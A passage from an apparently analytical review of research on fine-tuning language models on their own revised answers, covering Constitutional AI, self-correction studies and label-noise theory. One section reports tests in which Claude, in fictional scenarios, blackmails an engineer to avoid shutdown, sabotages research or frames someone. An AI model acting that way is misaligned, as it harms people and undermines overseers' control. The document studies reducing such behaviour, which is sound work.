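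He and colleagues are ambivalent about unfiltered revisions. In a follow-up, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on either unfiltered revisions or unfiltered answers from a larger model, LLaMA-70B, then trained both versions with reinforcement learning on Countdown. They tested the models on AIME24, counting a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts was right. The model that started from revisions solved 40%, compared with 23% for the one that started from LLaMA-70B's answers and 30% for a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. The researchers take this as a sign that revisions carry useful information even without a filter. But AIME24 has only thirty problems, so 40% and 23% are twelve problems and seven. The revisions and the answers also came from different models, so the comparison can't show that revising made the difference.

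### Learning to answer and learning to correct

Training on revisions can serve two aims. One is a better first answer with no revision at inference, as in *Constitutional AI*. The other is a model that is better at correcting itself when asked. Training that achieves one aim may not achieve the other.

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to train Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its own maths answers without being told whether they were right. They had the model produce many pairs of draft and revision, and fine-tuned it on those in which a wrong draft became a right answer. They also tried fine-tuning it on wrong answers paired with separately written right answers to the same problem. In a second version of each dataset, they added pairs in which both answers were right, so that the model would see examples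 of leaving a good answer alone. They tested the results on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Training | First answer right | Right after revision | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Successful revisions, plus right-to-right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
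| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones, plus right-to-right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning (SCoRe) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Fine-tuning on successful revisions raised first-answer accuracy by 2.8 points, or 14 problems. But it did not make the model better at revising. Revision still lowered its accuracy by 14.2 points, compared with 11.2 for the untrained model. The other versions mostly stopped changing right answers to wrong ones, but they corrected few additional wrong answers. In the last fine-tuned version, revision never changed whether an answer was right. Across all four versions, revision raised accuracy by at most 1.8 points.

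Kumar and colleagues identified two causes. The first, which they call behaviour collapse, is that a model can fit the training data by writing the best answer it can and then repeating it, which is easier than learning to find and fix mistakes. The fine-tuned models often made no edits. The second cause is distribution shift. The training data contain the old model's mistakes, but the trained model makes different ones. As training went on, the model became better at repairing a stored set of drafts but worse at repairing its own new drafts.

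Their remedy, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on answers that the model writes during training, which deals with the second problem. To prevent collapse, the first stage rewards only the revised answer and penalises the model for letting its first answers drift from the original model's. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the revision:

bonus = α × (score of the revision − score of the first answer)

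SCoRe scores a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0, then adds α to the reward if revision fixes a wrong answer, subtracts α if it spoils a right one, and adds nothing if correctness doesn't change. After training with this reward, revision raised accuracy by 4.4 points on MATH and by 12.2 points on HumanEval, a programming test on which the untrained model gained 3.0 points from revision. When Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve only a single answer, the model's first answers on MATH were 61.8% correct, slightly better than SCoRe's, but revision lowered accuracy to 59.4%.

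Behaviour collapse is not a problem for a developer who only wants good first answers. If a model writes the improved answer on its first attempt and then leaves it unchanged, it has learned what the training in *Constitutional AI* was meant to teach.

Later work found the same imbalance in reasoning models, which often keep examining an answer after reaching it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, analysed eight such models on five sets of maths problems and found that over 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged. They then fine-tuned two smaller models on stronger models' reasoning, cut off after an answer had appeared once, twice, and so on up to six times. All six training sets had the same number of tokens, so those with more reflection covered fewer questions. Training on the most reflection rather than the least raised final accuracy by 4.05 points,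 of which 3.75 came from better first answers and 0.3 from better correction.

To test whether the examples contained too few real corrections to teach self-correction, Kang and colleagues varied the share in which a wrong answer became right, from none to all. A higher share did not make the models more likely to correct a wrong answer, and accuracy showed no trend. Reinforcement learning aimed at right final answers did no better at teaching correction. One model gained 7.7 points from better first answers and 0.1 from reflection. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflective examples help because they show several ways of approaching a problem, which would improve the first attempt even if the model never learned to catch a mistake.

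Self-Distillation Zero seems to contradict this, because plain fine-tuning raised the benefit of revision on AIME24 from 1.1 to 5.0 points. The likely reason is that its reviser was told whether the draft was right, so it had to learn only what to do when an answer was wrong. Kumar and colleagues' model had to judge for itself whether an answer was right, and much of the damage in their experiment came from changing answers that were already right.

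The two uses of each training example also had different effects. Training the model only to write the whole answer, including the draft, from the question raised the eight-benchmark average to 56.4%, close to the 57.6% from using both, but revision then added only 2.5 points on AIME24. When the model was trained only to revise a given draft, revision added 4.6 points, but the average reached only 52.2%. So even with identical revisions, what the model learns depends on whether it must write the draft itself or is given it.

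## The supervised stage of Constitutional AI as evidence

Developers who train on revised maths answers can use a program to discard the wrong ones, but no such check exists for harmfulness. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned on all their revisions, including those that followed mistaken critiques, and got a less harmful model. This is the best-known result in favour of training on noisy revisions, but the experiment lacks a comparison needed to test the idea.

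### What went into the training set

Bai and colleagues started from 182,831 red-team prompts, which are designed to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them, and a pretrained model wrote the other 140,335 after seeing examples. The helpful assistant wrote the revised answers to these prompts and the unrevised answers to ordinary requests.

| Prompts | Number | Answers used per prompt | Training examples |
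|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team, written by people | 42,496 | 4 revisions | 169,984 |
| Red-team, written by a model | 140,335 | 4 revisions | 561,340 |
| Ordinary requests, written by people | 135,296 | 2 unrevised answers | 270,592 |

That makes about a million examples, 73% of them revisions. Training made a single pass over the data, in batches of 1,024 sequences and at half the pretraining learning rate. A single pass gives a model little chance to memorise any one bad revision, although the four revisions of a prompt can be nearly identical.

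Most of the 16 principles cover harmful, unethical or illegal content in general terms. A few are narrower, such as one about misogyny and one about whether the answer suits young children. Several critique requests assume the answer has a fault. In one, the model must give the strongest argument that its last answer was harmful in some way, and a model can produce such an argument about a harmless answer too. The model also sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers added examples of both to the prompt.

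One sample conversation from Bai and colleagues shows how noisy the process was. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the draft offers tips. The first revision advises strongly against theft and suggests food banks. The second critique calls this answer perfect, and the second revision barely changes it. The third critique is that the assistant should mention that theft is illegal, which the answer already does. The fourth is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, though no child appears in the conversation, and the last revision drops the point about the law. At least two of the four critiques are wrong or beside the point, yet all four revisions are harmless. More generally, Bai and colleagues found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and later ones made small changes.

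The supervised stage of Constitutional AI fine-tuned the pretrained model, which had to learn from the same million examples both how to act as an assistant and how to avoid harm. The paper's abstract, also used in the announcement (Anthropic, 2022), calls this model "the original model", which sounds like the helpful assistant.

### Whether the revisions were better than the drafts

Bai and colleagues measured the average gain by scoring drafts and revisions with three 52-billion-parameter preference models they had trained on human comparisons. One scored harmlessness, one helpfulness, and one a mixture of both. On red-team prompts, the harmlessness and mixed scores rose with each revision, while the helpfulness scores fell.

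Whether the average gain is positive therefore depends on which score a developer cares about. Some loss of helpfulness is intended, since explaining how to steal helps a user who wants to steal. The mixed score counts both helpfulness and harmlessness and still rose, so the average gain was probably positive on these prompts.

The size of the improvement is harder to judge because, as Bai and colleagues warn, preference models are less reliable at high scores. The rise from the draft to the first revision is the easiest to believe, because it matches what the researchers saw when they read samples. The later rises are more doubtful because they occur at higher scores and the researchers found those improvements less obvious when reading.

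The harmlessness comparisons were also collected when crowdworkers tended to reward evasive answers, so these preference models may score curt refusals too highly. This is less of a concern because Bai and colleagues report that the revisions were rarely evasive. Still, the crowdworkers in this experiment compared finished models rather than drafts and revisions, so the evidence that revisions are better than drafts comes from the preference models and the researchers' own reading.

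When the researchers skipped the critiques and asked for a revision directly, small models' revisions were more harmful, but large models did about as well as they had with critiques.

One likely reason the many bad critiques did so little damage is that the revision request repeats the instruction to remove harmful content, so a model can follow it without relying on the critique. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) uses a stricter prompt, which tells the reviser to improve the answer using only the critique, so a false critique would presumably do more harm.

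The other reason is that there are many acceptable ways to decline to help a thief, so a model that wrongly criticises a harmless answer will usually write another harmless answer, perhaps a more timid one. The damage rate for harm can therefore be low even when the critiques are poor, although some revisions make the answers less helpful. In calculation tasks, wrongly criticising a correct answer usually leads to an incorrect one, as happened with the materials-science questions in *MatSciBench*.

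Bai and colleagues' models were also fairly good at recognising harm. In 221 comparisons from earlier work, they could pick the better of two answers well over 90% of the time. Harmlessness thus resembles the tasks on which self-correction at inference works, where judging an answer is easier than producing one.

### What the trained model shows

Crowdworkers then held new conversations with the models, choosing between answers from two models at each turn. The researchers collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of their models, and converted the choices into Elo scores. On harmlessness, the model fine-tuned on revisions scored between the helpful assistant and the model trained on human harmlessness labels. It was less helpful than both.

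The new conversations are good evidence that the gain carries over to fresh prompts. But they were similar to the training prompts, so they aren't evidence that it extends to other kinds of harm.

The experiment gives less information about the other two premises of the argument from averages. It doesn't show whether the model copied the average quality of the revisions, because preference models scored the revisions while crowdworkers scored the trained model, and the two scales can't be compared. It also doesn't show whether good answers offset bad ones. An Elo score depends on how often people prefer a model's answers, so one disastrous answer in a thousand would barely lower the score.

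A more basic problem is that Bai and colleagues did not train a model on the unrevised drafts. To measure what revising contributed, they would have had to fine-tune the same pretrained model on the same prompts, with drafts in place of revisions. They did train four models on revisions, one on first revisions only, another on the first and second, and so on up to the fourth, but they don't report how the four compared.

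Without that control, each available comparison has another possible explanation. The fine-tuned model beat the pretrained one on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but the pretrained model had never learned to act as an assistant. The 270,592 ordinary answers alone could account for much of the gain in helpfulness.

The comparison with the helpful assistant is more relevant, but the two models differ in starting point and training method as well as data. The assistant had been trained with reinforcement learning for helpfulness, and Bai and colleagues found that its harmlessness declined in the later stages of that training, probably because it became more willing to help with dangerous tasks. A pretrained model trained to imitate the assistant's drafts might have been somewhat less harmful than the assistant simply because it imitated them imperfectly.

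This is unlikely to explain the whole result. The drafts were often quite harmful, and a model fine-tuned on 182,831 of them would very likely be harmful too. The missing control leaves more doubt about the size of the effect than about its direction.

The success of Constitutional AI as a whole is weak evidence about revisions in particular, because the supervised stage was only the first of two. Its main purpose was to move the model towards harmless answers so that the second stage, reinforcement learning, would need less exploration. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers, and these comparisons trained the preference model that supplied the reward. The finished assistant was significantly more harmless than the one fine-tuned on revisions.

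### The missing control, in 2026

Anthropic has since run the comparison in a different setting. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work to reduce "agentic misalignment". In the tests, Claude works on its own in a fictional scenario and can pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime).

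The researchers had Claude write scenarios in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. In one, a security architect for a power grid wonders whether to let software take bigger defensive measures without human approval. Claude reviewed and improved each prompt, then drafted an answer with extra instructions based on Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. A new instance of Claude read the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. The researchers then left out individual steps to see which mattered.

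| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Prompts improved, answers not rewritten | 19% |
| Answers rewritten, prompts not improved | 2% |
| Both | about 1% |

Fine-tuning on the drafts lowered the rate by about 3 points, and fine-tuning on the revisions lowered it by about 21. Kutasov and colleagues describe the effect of rewriting as a 19-fold reduction. The 18-point difference between the two is more reliable than that ratio, which depends on a rate so close to zero that 1% and 2% are within each other's error bars.

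This is much better evidence for the value of revising than the 2022 experiment. The same model wrote the drafts, rewrote them and was trained on the results. Claude had part of the constitution in its instructions when it wrote the drafts, so they were not needlessly weak. The gain also carried over to quite different prompts. In training, a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice in a chat, while in the tests Claude faced the dilemma itself and could act on it.

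Another experiment by Kutasov and colleagues shows how hard it can be to measure the average gain. They first fine-tuned Claude on about 10,000 transcripts that closely resembled the tests, filtered so that the assistant behaved properly in every one. This lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. They then had Claude produce transcripts under extra instructions about honesty, transparency and respect for rules, and removed the instructions before training. The best set of these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%. The assistant behaved properly in that set too, but was more likely to explain its ethical reasons.

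A developer who marked each answer only as good or bad would have seen no difference between the two sets. The formula with repair and damage rates would have given an average gain of zero, even though training on one set produced a far better model.

*Teaching Claude Why* does not establish how much noise the method can tolerate. Kutasov and colleagues do not report how many rewrites made an answer worse. If nearly all of them were improvements, the experiment supports training on good revisions but provides little evidence about bad ones. They tested the rewriting step on one dataset and one model, and they note that their tests cover only some of the ways a model might misbehave.

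*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) provides a second comparison between revised and unrevised answers. It studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad advice in one area begins to behave badly in others. The researchers rewrote only a selected part of the bad advice in a training set. Compared with training on the original set, training on the revised set lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 5.9 percentage points for Gemma 4 12B with medical advice and by 18.9 points for Qwen2.5-14B with financial advice.

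Rewriting the selected answers worked better than deleting them, by 5.1 points in the medical case and 14.9 in the financial one. The financial estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 3.4 to 26.4 points, and each condition had only three training runs. The selected answers were also bad to begin with, so the rewriter had little good content to damage. The experiment supports revising bad training data, whether or not the model being trained does the revising.

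### When the prompt does most of the work

A model can improve a lot from training on revised answers even when the revising itself contributes little. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini answer prompts with a list of principles in its context, score its own answer against each principle and revise where a score was low. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,664 of the revised answers. When tested without the principles in its prompt, the model's average score for following them rose from 1.68 before fine-tuning to 4.60 after, on a scale of 1 to 5.

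Showing the model the principles accounts for about 97% of the rise from 1.68 to 4.65, and revising accounts for about 3%. GPT-4.1-mini had the principles in view when it wrote its drafts, and on the test prompts for the same principles those drafts already scored 4.55, compared with 4.65 for its revisions. The low starting score is unsurprising because no model would follow some of the principles unasked, such as including a historical parallel from a non-Western context.

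Bell and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the drafts. If they had, it would probably have scored nearly as well as the one they trained on revisions.

Another of their results fits this reading. They trained GPT-4.1-mini with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate preference model. Each pair labelled the draft as worse and the revision as better, so the training signal came from the difference between the two. The average score rose only from 1.68 to 1.70. The comparison is imperfect because the DPO run used a learning-rate multiplier one twentieth as large and two passes over the data instead of three.

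Revising helped with the rarer failures. It lowered the share of principles that answers violated from 7.7% to 3.5%, a bigger change than the average score suggests. It is unclear whether the fine-tuned model shows the same improvement.

The same question applies to other versions of Constitutional AI. A reviser that is given a principle the drafter lacked has more information, and a developer could have given the drafter that information for less money. In the 2022 experiment, the assistant wrote its drafts without being shown any principle, so asking for a harmless answer in the first place might have produced some of the gain.

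### Replications on small open models

Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* gave an early recipe for using the method outside Anthropic. The most informative small replication is Xue Zhang's *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025). Zhang (not the Zhang who tested 29 models on BoolQ and GSM8K) used Llama 3-8B, which has less than a sixth of the parameters of Anthropic's largest model, and first taught it to follow instructions. The model then answered red-team questions, critiqued its answers and revised them. Zhang fine-tuned on 10,000 of the revisions, then applied DPO to 5,000 pairs of answers, using GPT-4o to choose the less harmful answer in each pair.

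| Test | Before | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts that succeeded | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

MT-Bench gives a score out of ten for general usefulness in two-turn conversations. The final model was much harder to misuse but somewhat less useful. It also had a strange habit of ending some answers by thanking the user and wishing them a great day with a smiley, over and over.

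Zhang attributed this to the revisions. Many of them contained runs of repeated emojis, and the fine-tuned model seems to have generalised from repeating emojis to repeating whole sentences. The mistake was consistent, so it did not average out. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Zhang did not train a model on cleaned revisions to see whether the fault disappeared.

All the scores after training come from the final model, so they do not show how much of the effect came from the revisions and how much from GPT-4o's choices. GPT-4o is far stronger than the model being trained, and it might account for much of the fall from 71% to 42%.

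Most of the drop in the MT-Bench score was in the second turn, perhaps partly because the training examples Zhang describes pair a question with a single revised answer. Zhang also doesn't mention any ordinary helpful answers in the training mixture, whereas Bai and colleagues used 270,592 of them.

Zhang concludes that small models may be unable to improve themselves because their output is not good enough, and that larger models do not have this problem. But Zhang's experiment used only one size of model, so it can't support that conclusion. Large models can pick up stock phrases too. When Bai and colleagues overtrained their model in the reinforcement learning stage, it began adding lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to red-team prompts.

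Other small models fail earlier, because their revisions are hardly better than their drafts. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested the critique and revision steps on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, without fine-tuning. They first removed the models' tendency to refuse by deleting a single direction from their internal activations. This made the models willing to write harmful drafts, much like Anthropic's helpful assistant.

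On 90 harmful prompts, revision clearly reduced harm in the two models built on Llama. It did much less for Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, whose critiques often failed to identify an answer as harmful. Some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often identified the problem but then added a warning and left the harmful content in place.

Fine-tuning Gemma-2 or Qwen2.5 on such revisions would probably help little, since the average gain was small. But the poor results may be partly a side effect of removing the models' refusals. Removing them lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy on a test of everyday moral judgement from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing, while the Llama-based models lost less than a point. Chacón Menke and Tan found that the altered Qwen2.5 almost always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong, yet could still identify harmful situations in multiple-choice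 questions.

A later test was more encouraging. *Statutory AI* (2026) ran four loops of critique and revision on answers from Mistral 7B, Qwen 30B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also without fine-tuning. By both judge models' ratings, average vulnerability fell by at least 42 percentage points. This is a large improvement, but the researchers did not test whether a model could learn it.

A replication of both stages of Constitutional AI allows an indirect check. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo-3-7B this way as a baseline for their own method, which teaches a model to draft, critique and revise within a single answer. A judge model then decided which model's answers better followed principles that neither had seen in training. When both models had the principles in their prompts, the judge preferred the answers from the new method in 77.1% of comparisons.

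They compared their method with both the Constitutional AI model and the untrained one, but they report no direct comparison between those two models. On medical prompts, their method beat the untrained model 84.2% of the time and the Constitutional AI model 72.4% of the time. On financial prompts, the figures were 70.2% and 59.0%. Their method won less often against the Constitutional AI model in both areas, which suggests that Constitutional AI training had helped that model follow new principles. As in Zhang's replication, the improvement may have come from the reinforcement learning stage.

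Some researchers avoid the weakness of small revisers by using a larger one. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 1,000 examples, half ordinary helpful answers and half safety answers that a 405-billion-parameter model had critiqued and revised. This is a sensible way to make a small model safer, but the small model learns from a much stronger one, so its improvement is not evidence that a model can learn from its own noisy revisions.

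### How laboratories use revised answers now

Anthropic still trains on text that Claude has rewritten. When the company published a new constitution in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude uses the constitution's principles to critique and revise its own responses during training. Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic has applied the techniques in their paper to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and they credit those techniques with part of the improvement in alignment since Claude 4. They don't isolate the effect of rewriting in those models.

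Anthropic now applies this rewriting not only to answers to users but also to invented training documents, such as blog posts, podcast transcripts and stories about AI systems that behave well. Claude drafts each document, and a new instance of Claude reviews it against the constitution and rewrites it if necessary. The average gain is probably higher than in the 2022 procedure because the reviser works from a detailed constitution and can leave a good draft alone, whereas the older critique requests often assumed that something was wrong.

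*Constitutional adapters* (2026) uses a similar pipeline, with Claude Opus 5 as generator, rewriter and scorer. It also builds a second set of training data in almost the same way from an invented handbook about careful work, which contains nothing about ethics or AI. Comparing the two sets can separate the effect of the constitution's content from the effect of training on polished text in general. The comparison can't measure the value of rewriting, because both sets were rewritten.

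The separate rewriting step may become unnecessary. Kutasov and colleagues got their results with Claude Sonnet 4, and they expect that newer models could write a good answer in a single step. We would expect this from the arithmetic of repair and damage, since better drafts leave less to repair.

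## How a trained model can come out better than its noisy examples

A trained model can be better than the average revision it was trained on, although the argument from averages treats the two as equally good. Errors that vary from one revision to the next are hard to learn, and at a low temperature the model mostly gives the answers that the revisions have in common.

### Fitting all the answers, then taking the most common one

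Suppose that for one kind of question, 40% of the revisions give the right answer and six wrong answers appear in 10% each. A model that fits these revisions closely assigns the answers these same probabilities, so it is right 40% of the time when sampled at temperature 1.

At T = 0.5, the sampling program squares each probability and rescales, which raises the right answer's probability from 40% to 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or 73%. At T = 0.25, it rises to 98%. A program that always picks the most likely answer, the limit as T approaches 0, is right every time, although 60% of the training examples were wrong. Nothing in the training marked the right answer as right, but it is the most common one because the errors are spread over six different answers. If half of the revisions had shared one wrong answer, the same procedure would return that answer every time.

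A developer could get a similar result without training by sampling many revisions of the same answer and taking a vote. But a vote needs many revisions per question. A training set may have only one, in which case the model has to pool revisions across similar questions. The trained model also answers without a draft or critique, so its probabilities average over the many drafts and critiques that could have come before the revision. Running the reviser at a low temperature doesn't produce this average, because the reviser follows a single draft and critique.

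A fair test compares the trained model with the original at the same low temperature. At the lowest temperature, a model always gives its most likely answer, so revisions help only if they change that answer from wrong to right. If drafts are right 40% of the time and their errors are scattered, training on revisions that are right 60% of the time gains nothing, because the most likely answer was already right. Suppose instead that drafts are right 30% of the time and give the same wrong answer 35% of the time. Training on revisions that are right 40% of the time and repeat that error 30% of the time would take the model from always wrong to always right, even though the average gain is only 10 points.

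### Long answers have no most common version

Many revisions of a maths answer can end in the same number, but two refusals to help hack a neighbour's wifi will almost never have the same wording. The model therefore has no single most common refusal to return.

Low temperature also acts on each token in turn rather than on the whole answer, which can produce the opposite of a majority vote. Suppose 60% of revisions refuse a request, split equally between the openings "I", "Sorry" and "Hacking", while the other 40% comply and open with "Sure". The most likely first token is "Sure", at 40%, compared with 20% for each of the others. A model that always picks the most likely token will therefore comply, even though most of its training examples refused.

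Smoothing should work better at points that many answers share, such as the last number in a calculation or a yes-or-no verdict. For free text, low temperature is better understood as a way to avoid unlikely tokens, which removes some slips but does not select the most common answer.

### The formal result, and a test on chess

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the idea using a model that learns from unlimited data to imitate several experts' answers to questions. The model "transcends" the experts if its average score is higher than the best expert's.

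In Zhang and colleagues' setting, every expert is equally likely to answer any given question. At T = 1, the model's probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities, so its score is the average of their scores and can't exceed the best expert's. Zhang and colleagues then prove that the model can beat the best expert at sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always choosing its most likely answer would do so.

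Their simplest case has one expert who knows the right answer but is noisy:

f(y | x) = ρ/|Y| + (1 − ρ) f*(y | x)

Here f* always answers correctly, |Y| is the number of possible answers, and ρ is the share of the time the expert picks an answer at random. If only one answer is right, the expert gives it with probability 1 − ρ + ρ/|Y| and gives each wrong answer with probability ρ/|Y|. The right answer is therefore the most likely whenever ρ is below 1, and a model that imitates this expert transcends it at a low enough temperature. In the example above, there are seven possible answers and ρ = 0.7.

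A single noisy expert is also the case most like a single reviser. But the formula makes the strong assumptions that the expert has no misconceptions and that every error is a uniformly random pick.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on games from the chess site Lichess. They trained language models of 50 million parameters to continue the written record of a game, one character at a time, without giving them the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths.

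At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. The proposed explanation is that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes scattered mistakes, but a 1500-rated player is not a noisy version of a 2000-rated one. Stronger players' moves varied less in positions common enough to compare, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

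The improvement came mostly from a few positions. In 100 games by the 1000 model against the weakest Stockfish, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by an average of only 2.15 points per position, but by more than 5 in some, so avoiding an occasional blunder seems to matter more than playing slightly better everywhere.

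Most positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data, so they don't have several recorded moves to take a vote over. The model must be generalising from similar positions, and a model trained on one revision per prompt would have to generalise from similar prompts in the same way. This is encouraging for self-revision, although a chess position has a small set of legal moves, while a prompt has far more possible responses.

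A smaller experiment tested language models on SQuAD 2.0, a set of short-answer questions about Wikipedia passages, and their scores improved at lower temperatures. This supports smoothing for short answers, but the experiment didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training data. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions its experts couldn't.

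### When the errors cancel

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of improvement skill denoising and sets out the conditions for it. All the experts must cover the same range of inputs, the test inputs must fall within that range, and the experts' errors must be uncorrelated.

Researchers invented a set of facts about fictional people and places and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held a fixed wrong belief about each of the others. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ten million paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most likely answer. For a typical fact, the correct answer was the most common one, because about 20 experts agreed on it while the other 80 were scattered over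 different errors. When the model instead sampled answers according to their probabilities (temperature 1), its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

The number of experts matters because each one repeats its own false beliefs. A hundred paragraphs by one expert contain the same errors, so a model trained to imitate them can't average those errors out. Similarly, drawing 100 revisions from one reviser doesn't cancel that reviser's repeated errors the way consulting 100 revisers can.

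*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* also describes two ways to improve on experts whose errors don't cancel, and both need more than one expert. In skill selection, experts write more often about what they know well, so the training data lean towards the better source on each topic. For two experts a and b, the condition is

E[(quality of a − quality of b) × (share of examples from a − share from b)] > 0

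where the average runs over the test inputs. With enough such experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each of them knew only 1% of the facts. In skill generalisation, the model combines facts that no single expert knew together. This was harder. A 1-billion-parameter model answered 34% of such questions, against 20% for a simple guessing rule, though it passed 60% when it could write out the intermediate step.

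A developer could try to get some of these benefits by having several different models write revisions. With a single reviser, only the first kind of improvement is possible, and only to the extent that the reviser's errors vary.

### How many wrong labels a model can tolerate

Researchers had studied training on wrong answers, mostly with image classifiers, long before anyone trained models on self-revisions. In the best-known study, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added copies with random labels.

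| Task | Random labels per correct one | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | over 90% |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 10 | over 85% |
| ImageNet (a thousand kinds of object) | 5 | over 70%, counting any of the top five guesses |

Counting the labels helps explain the MNIST result. Of the 101 labels for an image, one is correct by design and about ten of the random ones are correct by chance. Each of the nine wrong digits also gets about ten labels, so the correct digit leads by about one. That lead is enough for a classifier because it always outputs its highest-scoring class, which is in effect the same as sampling at the lowest temperature.

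Rolnick and colleagues also tried adding 20 random labels per correct label, with the random labels favouring particular wrong classes. Accuracy stayed high as long as the correct label was still the most common by at least a small margin.

A smaller margin takes more data to detect. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the classifier needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50. The whole training set grew 23-fold, from 22,000 to 510,000 images. Losing correct examples also did more harm than adding wrong ones, so replacing good data with noisy data does more damage than these experiments suggest.

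Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, later derived how the margin and the amount of data trade off. If the true answer to a question is certain, their measure of signal is simply the probability of the right label in the noisy data minus the probability of the commonest wrong one. In the example with seven answers it is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. For ordinary training that ignores the noise, the extra error is at most about

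ε + (1/κ) × √(V/n)

Here ε is the share of inputs whose signal is weaker than κ, V measures how flexible the model is, and n is the number of training examples. Halving the signal therefore requires four times as much data for the same bound.

For the random labels on MNIST, κ is 1/11 with ten random labels per correct label and 1/51 with fifty. The formula predicts that training with fifty takes 21.5 times as many examples as training with ten, close to the factor of 23 in the experiment. Part of this agreement may be luck, since the formula gives only an upper limit on the error. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no method of training on noisy labels can do much better in the worst case than treating every label as correct. Where the most common noisy label is wrong, more data of the same kind doesn't help.

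Language models tolerate random errors too. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained a small GPT-2 to predict web text after replacing half of the target tokens with random ones. They trained it for longer so that it still learned from as many correct tokens. Its loss on clean text, measured as the average negative log-probability per token, was 3.59, compared with 2.87 without the random replacements. They call this increase modest.

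The loss rose by 0.72 to 3.59, which means that the model gives the correct tokens about half as much probability as before. This rise can still be called "modest" because a perfect copy of the data would put half of its probability on random tokens, which alone would raise the loss by the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. The model seems to have learned the underlying language almost as well as before, while also copying the noise accurately. At T = 1, about half of the tokens it sampled would be random, but a low temperature should remove nearly all of them because the random half of the probability is spread over tens of thousands of tokens.

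Peng and Jin also tested errors more like those in revisions by having an early, half-trained version of the model write the flawed targets. When half of the targets were flawed, the loss rose by 31.5% for translation and 17.9% for summarisation. They attribute the difference to the longer input in summarisation, which limits how much a bad target can mislead the model.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

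Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied training on another model's mistakes. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. To find out what the larger model could do with good data, they also fine-tuned it on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. Their measure is

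performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student scores 0 if it does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it reaches its ceiling, the accuracy it would have had if trained on correct labels. In one image experiment, the supervisor was 56.6% accurate, the student 60.7% and the ceiling 63.7%, so the student recovered 4.1 of the 7.1 points between supervisor and ceiling, or 58%. A stronger student with the same supervisor reached 64.2% but recovered a smaller share of the gap, 42%, because its ceiling was 74.9%.

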